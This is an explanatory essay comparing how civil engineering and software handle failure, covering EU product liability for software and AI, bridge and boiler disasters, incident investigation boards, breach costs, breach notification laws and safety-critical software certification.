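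In another British case, the users were blamed. The Post Office gave its branch managers an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting based on its figures, mostly between 1999 and 2015. The courts generally presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and a branch manager had little chance of finding a defect in Fujitsu's program. Parliament overturned most of the convictions by law in 2024.

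### Strict liability for software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several obstacles that American claimants face. It replaces the 1985 product liability directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026 from "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither directive.

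The European Union's new directive, *liability for defective products* (2024), settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. According to its preamble, this holds whether a program runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Pure information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product.

Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a program that is merely slow or useless is not defective in this sense. A later update doesn't by itself make an older version defective.

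Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Under the directive, they lose this defence if the cause is software still under their control, including a faulty update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Companies have no general duty to supply updates, but one that leaves a dangerous vulnerability open may have to pay for the resulting injuries. Its liability is not reduced because a hacker exploited the vulnerability, but it can be reduced if a user carelessly failed to install the patch. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it is able to supply updates, so announcing the end of support may not end its liability.

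Manufacturers still have some defences. For example, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may drop this defence in some circumstances. How well it will work for software is unclear, because engineers could often have found a defect with more effort, though sometimes only through an impractical amount of testing.

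The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

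Contracts can't limit or exclude this liability to an injured person, so a clause like Timberline's would give no protection. The directive exempts open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product becomes liable for the software's defects. Offering software free in return for personal data usually counts as a commercial activity.

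### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The old €500 threshold for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The directive does not cover purely financial loss, data leaks or most damage to businesses.

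| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A faulty medical app causes an overdose | Yes |
| An update erases family photos that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| An update erases a company's customer records | No |
| Hackers steal birth dates and identity numbers | No, but data protection law may allow a claim |
| An airline cancels flights after its computers crash | No |
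| An AI agent makes a purchase that loses its user money | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that their AI agents cause, and that the directive would not change this. The directive also would not have helped most of the people and companies in the two American cases, because Delta is a company that lost money and Equifax's victims suffered a leak. A hospital patient might have had a claim if they could show that they were injured because the CrowdStrike update disabled equipment.

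European law will soon treat a software company more strictly for such harm than American law usually treats an engineer, who generally has to pay only if negligent. European law leaves most everyday losses from outages to contracts, as the economic loss rule does in the United States. The EU deals with security separately, for example through the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

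### Which countries are ready

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress.

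Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, dated the parliamentary vote to 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on 1 December that the law had passed and would apply from 9 December. Austria had only consulted on a draft, and according to Januschewsky, its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive, though that country's courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

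Older software will stay under the 1985 rules, which didn't mention software. An ordinary patch doesn't change that, but an update that substantially modifies a program counts as putting a new product on the market. Courts will have to decide when an online service that changes every day has been substantially modified.

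## What does each field do to learn from a failure?

A lawsuit can reveal why something failed, but it may take years, and the parties often settle first. Both fields also learn from failures outside court. In civil engineering, this process at its best leads to a rule that later designers and owners must follow. Software companies mostly investigate their own failures and decide for themselves what to publish and repair.

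### Exploding boilers

Steam boiler accidents eventually led to rules, although it took about a century. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who specialises in safety, told this history to software engineers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. She gave it as a keynote address in 1992, according to Misa's *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025). IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted it in 2021.

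James Watt opposed high-pressure engines because he expected them to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built them, and boilers on steamboats began to blow up. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing because nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler. The designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices. Operators and owners took most of the blame.

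The Franklin Institute, a research society in Philadelphia, studied boilers for six years with the US government's first grant for technological research. It corrected popular theories about steam, set out how to build safer boilers and asked Congress to regulate them. Congress first required compensation for the families of passengers killed through neglect but set no standard for inspections, and explosions did not decline. A stricter law in 1852 reduced explosions, but only on steamboats. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had begun enforcing high standards in the late 19th century.

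One explosion that year, in Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then set up a board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, published a national standard in 1915, and most states later wrote it into law, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

In 1992, Leveson compared software to early boilers, because engineers were using it to control dangerous machines without a science of how it failed. One example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses after its makers had replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. Leveson advised engineers to keep such programs simple and to back them up with physical devices.

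The parallel fits the causes of accidents better than the cure. The Franklin Institute could establish facts about steam that held for every boiler, but people investigating a software failure often find a mistake specific to one program. Some mistakes recur, though, such as the overflowing counter that cut off Intrado's emergency calls, and programmers could write rules against those.

### Two collapses that changed the rules

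Engineers learned about wind from the failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, though one of them had raised doubts about the design before it was built. Holloway's *From Bridges and Rockets, Lessons for Software Systems* describes how officials rejected the state highway department's $11 million design, which had trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the road. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge designer, used a new theory to justify girders only 8 feet deep, and the bridge cost $6.4 million. Theodore Condron, who reviewed the plans for a federal lender, noticed that the main span was 72 times as long as the bridge was wide, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge, the next most slender. Condron suggested widening the deck from 39 to 52 feet, but he could not prove that the design was unsafe and deferred to Moisseiff's reputation.

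The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Three engineers appointed by a federal agency reported on the collapse in less than five months. They cleared the designers, who had followed accepted practice. Wind testing then became standard for new suspension bridges. But wind had already destroyed ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, and most engineers in 1940 were surprised to learn this.

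The Silver Bridge, a road bridge over the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio, collapsed during the evening rush hour on 15 December 1967, killing 46 people. It hung from chains of steel bars, with only two bars side by side in each link. One bar snapped because of a crack about an eighth of an inch deep, and the other could not hold the load alone.

At the time, no national rule required bridge inspections. Congress called for one in 1968, and the first national standards, issued in 1971, required an inspection at least every two years. Congress extended them in 1978 to public road bridges that had received no federal money. After the Mianus and Schoharie Creek collapses in the 1980s, the government added special inspections for members whose failure could bring down a whole bridge and for underwater foundations.

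The inspection rules would probably not have saved the Silver Bridge, because the NTSB concluded that inspectors could not have found the crack without taking the joint apart. But the collapse showed Congress that nobody was systematically checking the country's bridges, and the rules dealt with that wider problem.

### Investigators and confidential reports

The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes a full report along with much of its evidence. Lawyers cannot use any of the report's analysis or conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use the underlying facts, so companies have less reason to fear the report. The NTSB cannot order changes, but the transport secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. The NTSB investigates only a few of the roughly 128 bridge collapses that Cook expected each year.

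Confidential reporting schemes let engineers learn from mistakes that never led to a collapse. The best known is CROSS, which began in Britain in 2005 and now has sister schemes in the United States and Australia. An engineer who reports a problem gives their name so that staff can ask questions. Staff then remove anything that would identify the people or the project, volunteer experts add comments, and CROSS publishes the result in a free database.

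CROSS cannot make anyone act on what it learns. In 2018 part of the roof of an English primary school collapsed on a weekend, when the building was empty. The roof was made of a lightweight concrete that can fail with little warning, and in May 2019 the committee that then oversaw CROSS issued an alert about the material. The government did not tell schools to close buildings that contained it until August 2023, when the order affected more than 100 schools. English law now also requires those responsible for tall residential buildings to report serious structural and fire risks to a regulator.

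### Bowed plates in Minneapolis

Inspectors had examined the I-35W bridge many times before it collapsed in 2007. Photographs taken in 1999 and 2003 showed that some of its gusset plates had bowed at the joints where the collapse later began. Inspectors who noticed the bowing assumed it dated from construction. The plates were half an inch thick, about half what they needed to be, but engineers seldom included gusset plates when calculating a bridge's safe load because they expected the joints to be stronger than the beams. After the collapse, the FHWA told states to include gusset plates in these calculations.

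The engineer J. Lawrence Lee (2009), in *Reactions to Infrastructure Failures*, called this "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's engineers knew that seals in the shuttle's boosters were sustaining damage that the design did not allow. Each successful flight made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in 1986 and killed the crew. Lee argued that the same thing happened with the plates because the bridge kept standing.

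The term fits Minneapolis less well than NASA. NASA's engineers analysed the damage and repeatedly judged it acceptable, while the bridge inspectors apparently never recognised the bowing as a sign of weakness. The result was the same because in both cases people treated the lack of a disaster so far as evidence of safety.

Software teams can make the same mistake with warning messages. On the morning of Knight Capital's 2012 trading disaster, its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because the firm had not set them up as alerts and staff did not usually read them as they arrived.

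### The Key Bridge and the limit for ship strikes

In 1980 a freighter struck the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, and 35 people died. AASHTO published guidance on ship strikes in 1991 and added a risk calculation to its design rules in 1994. For the most important bridges, the chance of collapse from a ship strike must be below 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit was binding only for new designs. AASHTO recommended that owners assess older bridges too, but neither it nor the FHWA could require this, according to Jimenez, Chakroborty and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Such Thing as Free Shipping*.

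Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which opened in 1977, was one of the older bridges. At a harbour safety committee meeting in 2006, a state transport official pointed out that the guidance did not apply to it, and another official said that a large ship could bring it down. The committee discussed protecting the piers at several later meetings but had no authority to order anything. The minutes appear in the NTSB's final report on the collapse, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

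Early on 26 March 2024, the containership Dali lost power on its way out of the harbour. A label had kept a wire from fitting properly into its connector, and the connection came loose. The engine stopped and the crew lost control of the rudder. They restored power in 58 seconds, but a second blackout followed because they had been feeding two generators with a pump that did not restart by itself. The ship hit a bridge pier four minutes after the first blackout. Police had cleared the bridge of traffic less than a minute earlier, but nobody warned the road crew, and six workers died.

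The NTSB then did the calculation that AASHTO had recommended to the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority. The result was a 0.0029 chance per year of collapse from a ship strike, or about 1 in 340, almost 30 times the limit. The NTSB also found 68 other bridges, with 30 owners, that had not been assessed using recent ship traffic, and asked the owners to do this assessment.

Jimenez and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used ship-tracking data to estimate how often large ships will hit American bridges. They expected a strike on the Key Bridge about once in 33 years, which is consistent with the NTSB's figure if about one strike in ten would have destroyed the bridge. They also identified 54 high-risk bridges and expected a ship to hit one of them about every 2.3 years. These estimates include strikes that would not cause a collapse, and many would be glancing blows.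 Between 1960 and 2011, 17 American bridges collapsed after vessels hit them, about one every three years, but that count includes barges and smaller vessels.

Protecting the Key Bridge's two main piers might have cost $100 million, an engineering professor told ASCE. The NTSB puts the cost of replacing the bridge at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. At a collapse risk of 0.0029 a year, the expected loss from rebuilding alone was about $14 million a year, so protection that removed the whole risk would have paid for itself in about seven years. Michael Shields, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, told ASCE that few owners had assessed their older bridges after the Florida collapse because assessment was only recommended. He wants it to be compulsory.

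### The post-mortem that blames no one

Software teams learn from failures mainly through the post-mortem, a written account by the people who dealt with the failure. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* describes the usual contents: a timeline, the harm done, the causes, and a list of repairs, each assigned to a named person. The post-mortem's writers assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew at the time. If an engineer deleted the wrong file, they ask why the system let one person delete it and why nobody could restore it.

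GitLab, a company that hosts other teams' programs, followed this approach in January 2017 after an engineer working late deleted its main database by mistake. The company found that none of its five backup methods was working properly, so it recovered the data from a copy an employee had happened to make about six hours earlier. It lost the comments, new accounts and other database records from those six hours, but not the programs its users had stored. GitLab streamed the repair live and published a detailed account that did not name the engineer.

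Companies can publish much faster than public investigators. CrowdStrike explained its faulty update in detail within three weeks, while the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Key Bridge collapse. When Microsoft's email service failed around the world for most of a day in November 2026, Microsoft published a preliminary report within days. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) summarises the findings. A defect introduced in July had coincided with a surge in traffic while 14 percent of capacity was already offline. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect partly because they concentrated on weaker machines. Other companies could use this frank admission to check their own tests for the same gap.

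But no outsider has to confirm such a report, and a company can be wrong about what caused its own failure. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior US officials' email. Microsoft published a likely explanation for the theft that September. It later found no evidence for that explanation, but did not correct the account until the following March, after a government review board repeatedly asked about it.

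### What lawyers keep private

Companies usually reveal much less after a data leak than after an outage, because people may sue. In the United States, a company can have its lawyers hire the investigators so that the investigators' findings may count as confidential legal work. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited which employees could see the findings, and sometimes prevented investigators from writing a report.

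Court decisions have encouraged this caution. A 2019 breach at the bank Capital One exposed data on about 100 million Americans, and in 2020 a court ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the people suing it. The bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and several regulators, and the court concluded that it would have commissioned similar work without any lawsuit. A company that uses a report to improve its security therefore makes the report harder to keep secret.

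The public can still learn the details of a failure if someone outside the company has the power to demand them. Much of what is known about Equifax's failures, including the expired certificate that hid the theft, comes from investigations by Congress and its auditors.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had a body for software that resembled the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members, from government and industry, joined in February 2022. It completed three reviews, which covered a defect in Log4j (a free program that thousands of other programs rely on), the hacking group Lapsus$, and the theft of the officials' email. In the last, published in 2024, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and made public the company's delay in correcting its explanation. Microsoft's president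 told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation, and it could review only incidents that senior officials assigned to it. None of its three reviews dealt with an accidental outage. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the board, drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress never gave the board a basis in law, so DHS could end it with a memo. In January 2025, DHS dismissed every member in a memo that cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The dismissals also ended the board's investigation of the Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

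In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked DHS in a letter to bring the board back (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Some Republicans objected that its structure had no safeguard against conflicts of interest. The board still had no members in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had outages within six days. The organisations were largely left to investigate themselves. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) called their explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate, and wished for an independent one.

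Congress has two proposals for a successor. In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and companies' failures of oversight (Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Markey's board would have subpoena power. In November, two House members, one from each party, proposed a board to find the root causes of cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta (2026), *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Both bills expire if they do not pass by 3 January 2027.

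### Who finds out, and who has to act

| Type of inquiry | Who investigates | What the public sees | Must anyone follow its advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigation | A federal agency with subpoena power | The full report and much of the evidence | No |
| CROSS report | Volunteer experts, working from an engineer's account | The account, with names removed | No |
| Company post-mortem | The company | Whatever the company chooses | Only if the company's managers insist |
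| Inquiry run by lawyers | A firm hired by the company's lawyers | Usually nothing | No |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025 | Officials and industry experts without subpoena power | A full report | No |

Bridge investigators reveal more than software companies do, but they have no more power to enforce their advice. The FHWA, however, can turn a finding about bridges into a requirement for every state, as it did with inspections. Most software has no equivalent regulator, so companies can choose whether to read the Microsoft report and act on it. Europe has started to move away from this voluntary approach. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. The public does not usually receive these warnings.

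### Does blame help or hurt?

KSL's *Misplaced wire label, other mishaps likely caused collision, Baltimore bridge collapse* notes that the NTSB does not assign blame. Software teams leave blame out of their post-mortems for a similar reason. People who expect punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody else can learn from them. Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found some support for this in a 1996 study of eight hospital units. Units whose nurses described better leadership and teamwork recorded more medication errors, probably because staff were more willing to report them. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but the finding suggests that a low count of recorded errors can be a bad sign.

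Lee similarly argued that looking for a culprit in the Minneapolis bridge collapse would lead to the wrong fix, because nobody involved stood to gain from it and everyone who reviewed the design had missed the same mistake. But the lack of a motive does not rule out fault. Daniel Duncan did not want the Hyatt walkways to fall either, and he had still failed to do the calculations.

The opposing argument is that organisations facing no consequences have little reason to pay for repairs. Maryland faced no penalty for leaving the Key Bridge unassessed for three decades. Even after the NTSB's findings, the state's transport authority said the collapse was the "sole fault" of the ship, according to CBS News. A software company can likewise write an honest post-mortem and never make the repairs it lists. Penalties alone do not guarantee safety, though. Early steamboat laws made negligent companies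 pay but did not reduce explosions.

The two positions conflict less when they apply to different people. A company can protect the engineer who admits a mistake, while a regulator or court penalises the company for not fixing the cause. Denmark's aviation law applies both protection and punishment to the same person. Since 2001, air traffic controllers and pilots who promptly report their own mistakes have been safe from punishment, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage or drug use, but failing to report is an offence. Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows that people had been keeping quiet, but not how many of the problems were later fixed.

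## Is software less reliable because its failures cost its makers little?

A company that loses little when its software fails, as is often the case with data leaks, has little reason to prevent the next failure. If this explains why software fails so often, software should be reliable wherever its makers bear the cost of failure. Makers of aircraft, spacecraft and medical devices can lose far more, but most of them also answer to a regulator, so it is hard to tell whether the potential losses or the regulation makes their software safer.

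### Why a company might refuse a good precaution

In a hypothetical case, a company stores customer records, and a leak would do $50 million of harm in total. A security control costing $1 million a year would cut the annual chance of a leak from 10 percent to 5 percent. This would lower the expected harm from $5 million a year to $2.5 million, so society would gain $2.5 million a year at a cost of $1 million.

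If the company instead bears only a fifth of the harm, and its customers and their banks bear the rest, a leak costs the company $10 million. The control then saves it an average of $0.5 million a year, half the control's price, so the company doesn't buy it. It would buy the control only if it bore more than 40 percent of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality.

A government can make the company pay for more of the harm, through damages or fines, or it can require the control. Making the company pay works only if the company judges the risk correctly. Suppose it had to pay the whole $50 million but believed that the control would cut the chance of a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would expect the control to save it $0.5 million a year and would still refuse the control.

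Bridge owners can have weak incentives too. After the Key Bridge collapsed, Congress agreed to cover the full cost of replacing it.

### What a leak costs the company

Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation estimated that a typical breach cost an American company about $200,000, roughly what it spent on information security in a year, and that most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue (*Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses*, 2016). The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense to spend too little on security and pay for the breaches.

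Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* covers about 70,000 American insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025. Among the claims insurers paid, half involved losses below $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000, and one in 40 more than $5 million. For organisations with over $250 million in revenue, the median loss was about $283,000, or roughly 0.1 percent of a year's revenue at most. Insurance doesn't cover every loss, so the true costs were probably higher. But Verizon also left out claims too small to exceed the deductible, which raises the median.

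The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) uses losses from public records, such as lawsuits and company filings, which probably overrepresent large cases. The median loss for 2015 to 2024 was about $603,000, but the average was $14 million because a few very large losses pull it up. For the same reason, IBM's (2026) worldwide average of $4.99 million per breach is consistent with the much smaller medians.

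These costs are rising. Verizon's median cost rose by 80 percent between 2019 and 2024, while American consumer prices rose by about 23 percent. Cyentia's median rose from about $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and from 0.08 to 0.65 percent of the affected company's annual revenue. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the loss exceeded a year's revenue.

Most of this growth comes from incidents that hurt the company itself. Cyentia's median loss from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, rose about 20-fold to $3.2 million. Over the same period, the median for accidental disclosure and misuse by insiders fell from about $150,000 to $6,900. Cyentia suspects this median fell because companies now have to report minor leaks they once kept quiet. Even so, the contrast fits the externality argument, because customers bear much of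 the harm when a company exposes their records.

The organisation that pays for an incident often did not write the software. About 2 percent of Verizon's claims involved attacks or crippling defects in software from a supplier. The customers' median loss in these cases was about $253,000, and one in 40 cost over $100 million, which was as much as the policies would cover. A contract may let the supplier pay only a small part of these losses, as Delta's dispute with CrowdStrike showed.

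### Do investors and customers punish a leak?

A leak can also hurt a company's share price. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Dewan and Ali, 2025) examined 776 attacks on listed American companies between 2012 and 2022 and found that a company lost about $309 million of market value on the day of the news. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) covered the same years and found an average fall of about 0.9 percent, which was no longer statistically significant after allowing for share prices that move together and swing more widely around such news. Data breaches stood out, with an average fall of 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion. If that figure is right, a leak reduces a company's market value by far more than the leak's direct costs.

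Studies of American companies in more recent years report larger falls in share price but use weaker methods. Clare and Coggeshall (2026), in *Discerning Cyber Risk*, followed 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people. A year later, the companies' shares had done about 4.9 percent worse than the market average. The gap had shrunk from 2.6 percent after 101 trading days to 1.6 percent after 151 before widening again, so the one-year gap is hard to attribute to the original incidents. They did not report whether chance could explain it, and their corporate group sells cyber-risk scores.

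*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 reports of serious incidents that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Shares fell by an average of 3.1 percent between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.5 percent, while shares in larger ones rose 0.4 percent. Block did not adjust for market-wide price movements. Block also sorted companies by their current value, so a company that had lost much of its value since the incident could count as small.

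Customers may be more forgiving than investors. In 2014 the retailer Home Depot announced that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a branch of its main rival, Lowe's, with 114 that had none that close. Customers who wanted to punish Home Depot could switch more easily where there was a Lowe's nearby, but the researchers found no evidence that those stores lost more business.

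The sales estimate was imprecise and is consistent with a fall of up to about 16 percent. The estimate for visits was more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5 percent. This comparison would not detect customers avoiding all Home Depot stores equally. In its warning to investors about the leak, Home Depot mentioned legal and repair costs but no loss of sales.

### Laws that make companies admit a leak

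Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked. These laws can reduce harm in two ways. People who know about a leak can protect themselves, for example by blocking new loans in their name. Companies also have more reason to prevent leaks, because they have to pay for letters, call centres and credit monitoring, and their reputation may suffer. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, described the second effect as a way of reducing the externality.

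Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, measured the laws' effect using identity theft complaints to the FTC. The number of reported breaches can't show whether the laws work, because companies report more breaches once they have to. States passed their laws in different years between 2002 and 2009, so the study compared changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in the others. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. By the highest estimate they cited, breaches caused 35 percent of known identity theft, so the total would have fallen by only about 2 percent.

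Complaints are an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain, and many do not know how the thief got their details. The size of the externality is also disputed. Romanosky and colleagues quote critics of the laws who point out that businesses, not consumers, already bear about 90 percent of the cost of identity fraud. But these businesses include banks, card issuers and shops that had nothing to do with the leak, so the company that lost the data may still avoid most of the cost.

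Later studies disagree about the laws' effects. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examines the laws' provisions separately, using identity theft complaints since 2000. Basic notification rules, and rules that let victims sue, each reduced complaints by about 3 to 5 percent. Also requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10 percent. Where companies had to disclose even low-risk leaks, complaints rose by about 5 percent, perhaps because people who receive too many warnings start to ignore them. Kesari found the largest effects in provisions that help consumers protect themselves, and thinks trying to punish companies through their reputations might backfire.

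Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Their count of breaches may suffer from the reporting problem that Romanosky and colleagues avoided, but they also found no fall in later misuse of the data. As far as anyone can show, then, the laws have done little to make companies more careful. The laws also added only modest costs, so these findings don't show what companies would do if they had to bear most of the harm.

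### How regulators certify aircraft software

An airliner crash can cost the manufacturer billions of dollars, so aircraft software is a better test of this explanation. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how regulators approve it. They certify only complete aircraft or engines, because many dangers arise when separate systems affect one another. The manufacturer considers what would happen if each function stopped, went wrong or acted when it shouldn't. The more severe the worst result, the rarer the failure must be and the stricter the rules the programmers must follow.

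| Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft can't fly and land safely | 1 in a billion flight hours | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: safety margins shrink sharply, or the crew can't cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Minor | – | D | 28 |
| None | – | E | 0 |

The objectives in the table come from DO-178B, an industry guideline published in 1992. According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C?*, the current version has 71 objectives for level A, and someone who did not do the original work must check 30 of them. Programmers have to link every part of the program to a written requirement and to a test. They must write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the program the tests run. If the tests never reach a part of the program, either a requirement is missing or that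 part shouldn't be there.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the oversight to manufacturers' employees whom it approves. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest, but argues that insiders know the system better and that the FAA could not supply enough inspectors itself.

*DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, by the certification consultancy AFuzion, says that certified software costs more and takes longer to develop than good financial or consumer software, and that the gap grows with each certification level. Companies seldom publish their internal data, so outsiders can't easily calculate how much safety the extra money buys.

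When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any aircraft crash in passenger service to a software error, although software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. Software had also made flying safer. Systems that warn pilots when they risk flying into the ground had largely eliminated a type of crash that once caused half of all aviation deaths.

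Rushby could not say exactly why certification worked. The objectives concern whether a program is correct, while the limits concern how often it may fail. Rushby connected the two with a simple bound:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is flawed × chance that a flawed program fails

Rushby thought, based on known incidents, that recent flight software might fail about once in 10 million hours or more often, at least 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures. If testing the whole aircraft reduces the chance that faulty software fails in a given hour to about 1 in 1,000, certification needs to reduce the chance that the software has a fault only to about 1 in 10,000 to reach the rate of once in 10 million hours. Rushby also credited the industry's careful accident investigations, slow pace of change and small number of experienced companies. He found that nearly every flight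 software failure began with a mistake in the requirements, not in the programming.

### The Space Shuttle

Aviation has both costly failures and regulation, so we can't use it to separate their effects. The Space Shuttle comes closer to isolating the effect of cost, because NASA had no outside regulator to approve its flight software. In a 1996 Fast Company article, the journalist Charles Fishman described the team that maintained that software. About 260 people looked after 420,000 lines of code on a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 a line. The last three versions had one known error each, and the last 11 had 17 in total.

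By Hoare's estimate of one to ten errors per thousand lines, an ordinary program of that size would reach customers with 420 to 4,200 errors. The comparison somewhat overstates the Shuttle team's advantage, because each new version was mostly old, well-tested code. The team also worked slowly. To add satellite navigation, it changed about 6,400 lines, and the specification for that change was 2,500 pages long. One group wrote the program and another tried to find its mistakes. When someone found an error, the team looked for the flaw in its own process that had let the error through, then searched for similar errors elsewhere.

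The extra care did not prevent every problem. The Shuttle's first launch, in April 1981, was delayed by two days because its main computers could not synchronise with a backup that ran a separately written program. But software did not cause the loss of Challenger or Columbia. NASA bore the cost of failure, understood the danger, paid for prevention and supervised the contractor closely, and few buyers of software do all four.

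### The Therac-25

Medical devices can also kill patients, but Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, did not take enough care with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries.

If an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, one defect could let the machine fire a beam at the strength meant for X-rays without the parts that normally weaken it. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same defect, but its hardware locks stopped the beam. Another defect involved a counter that returned to zero after every 256 steps. The program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was at zero. Intrado's emergency-call software later failed for a similar reason.

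AECL could expect lawsuits if its machine hurt people, and the victims and their families did sue. But in its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After one overdose, the company blamed a switch, replaced it, and said the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. More overdoses followed within months. AECL was like the company in the example that bears all the harm but underestimates the risk. The threat of lawsuits gave it little reason to fix a problem it didn't think it had.

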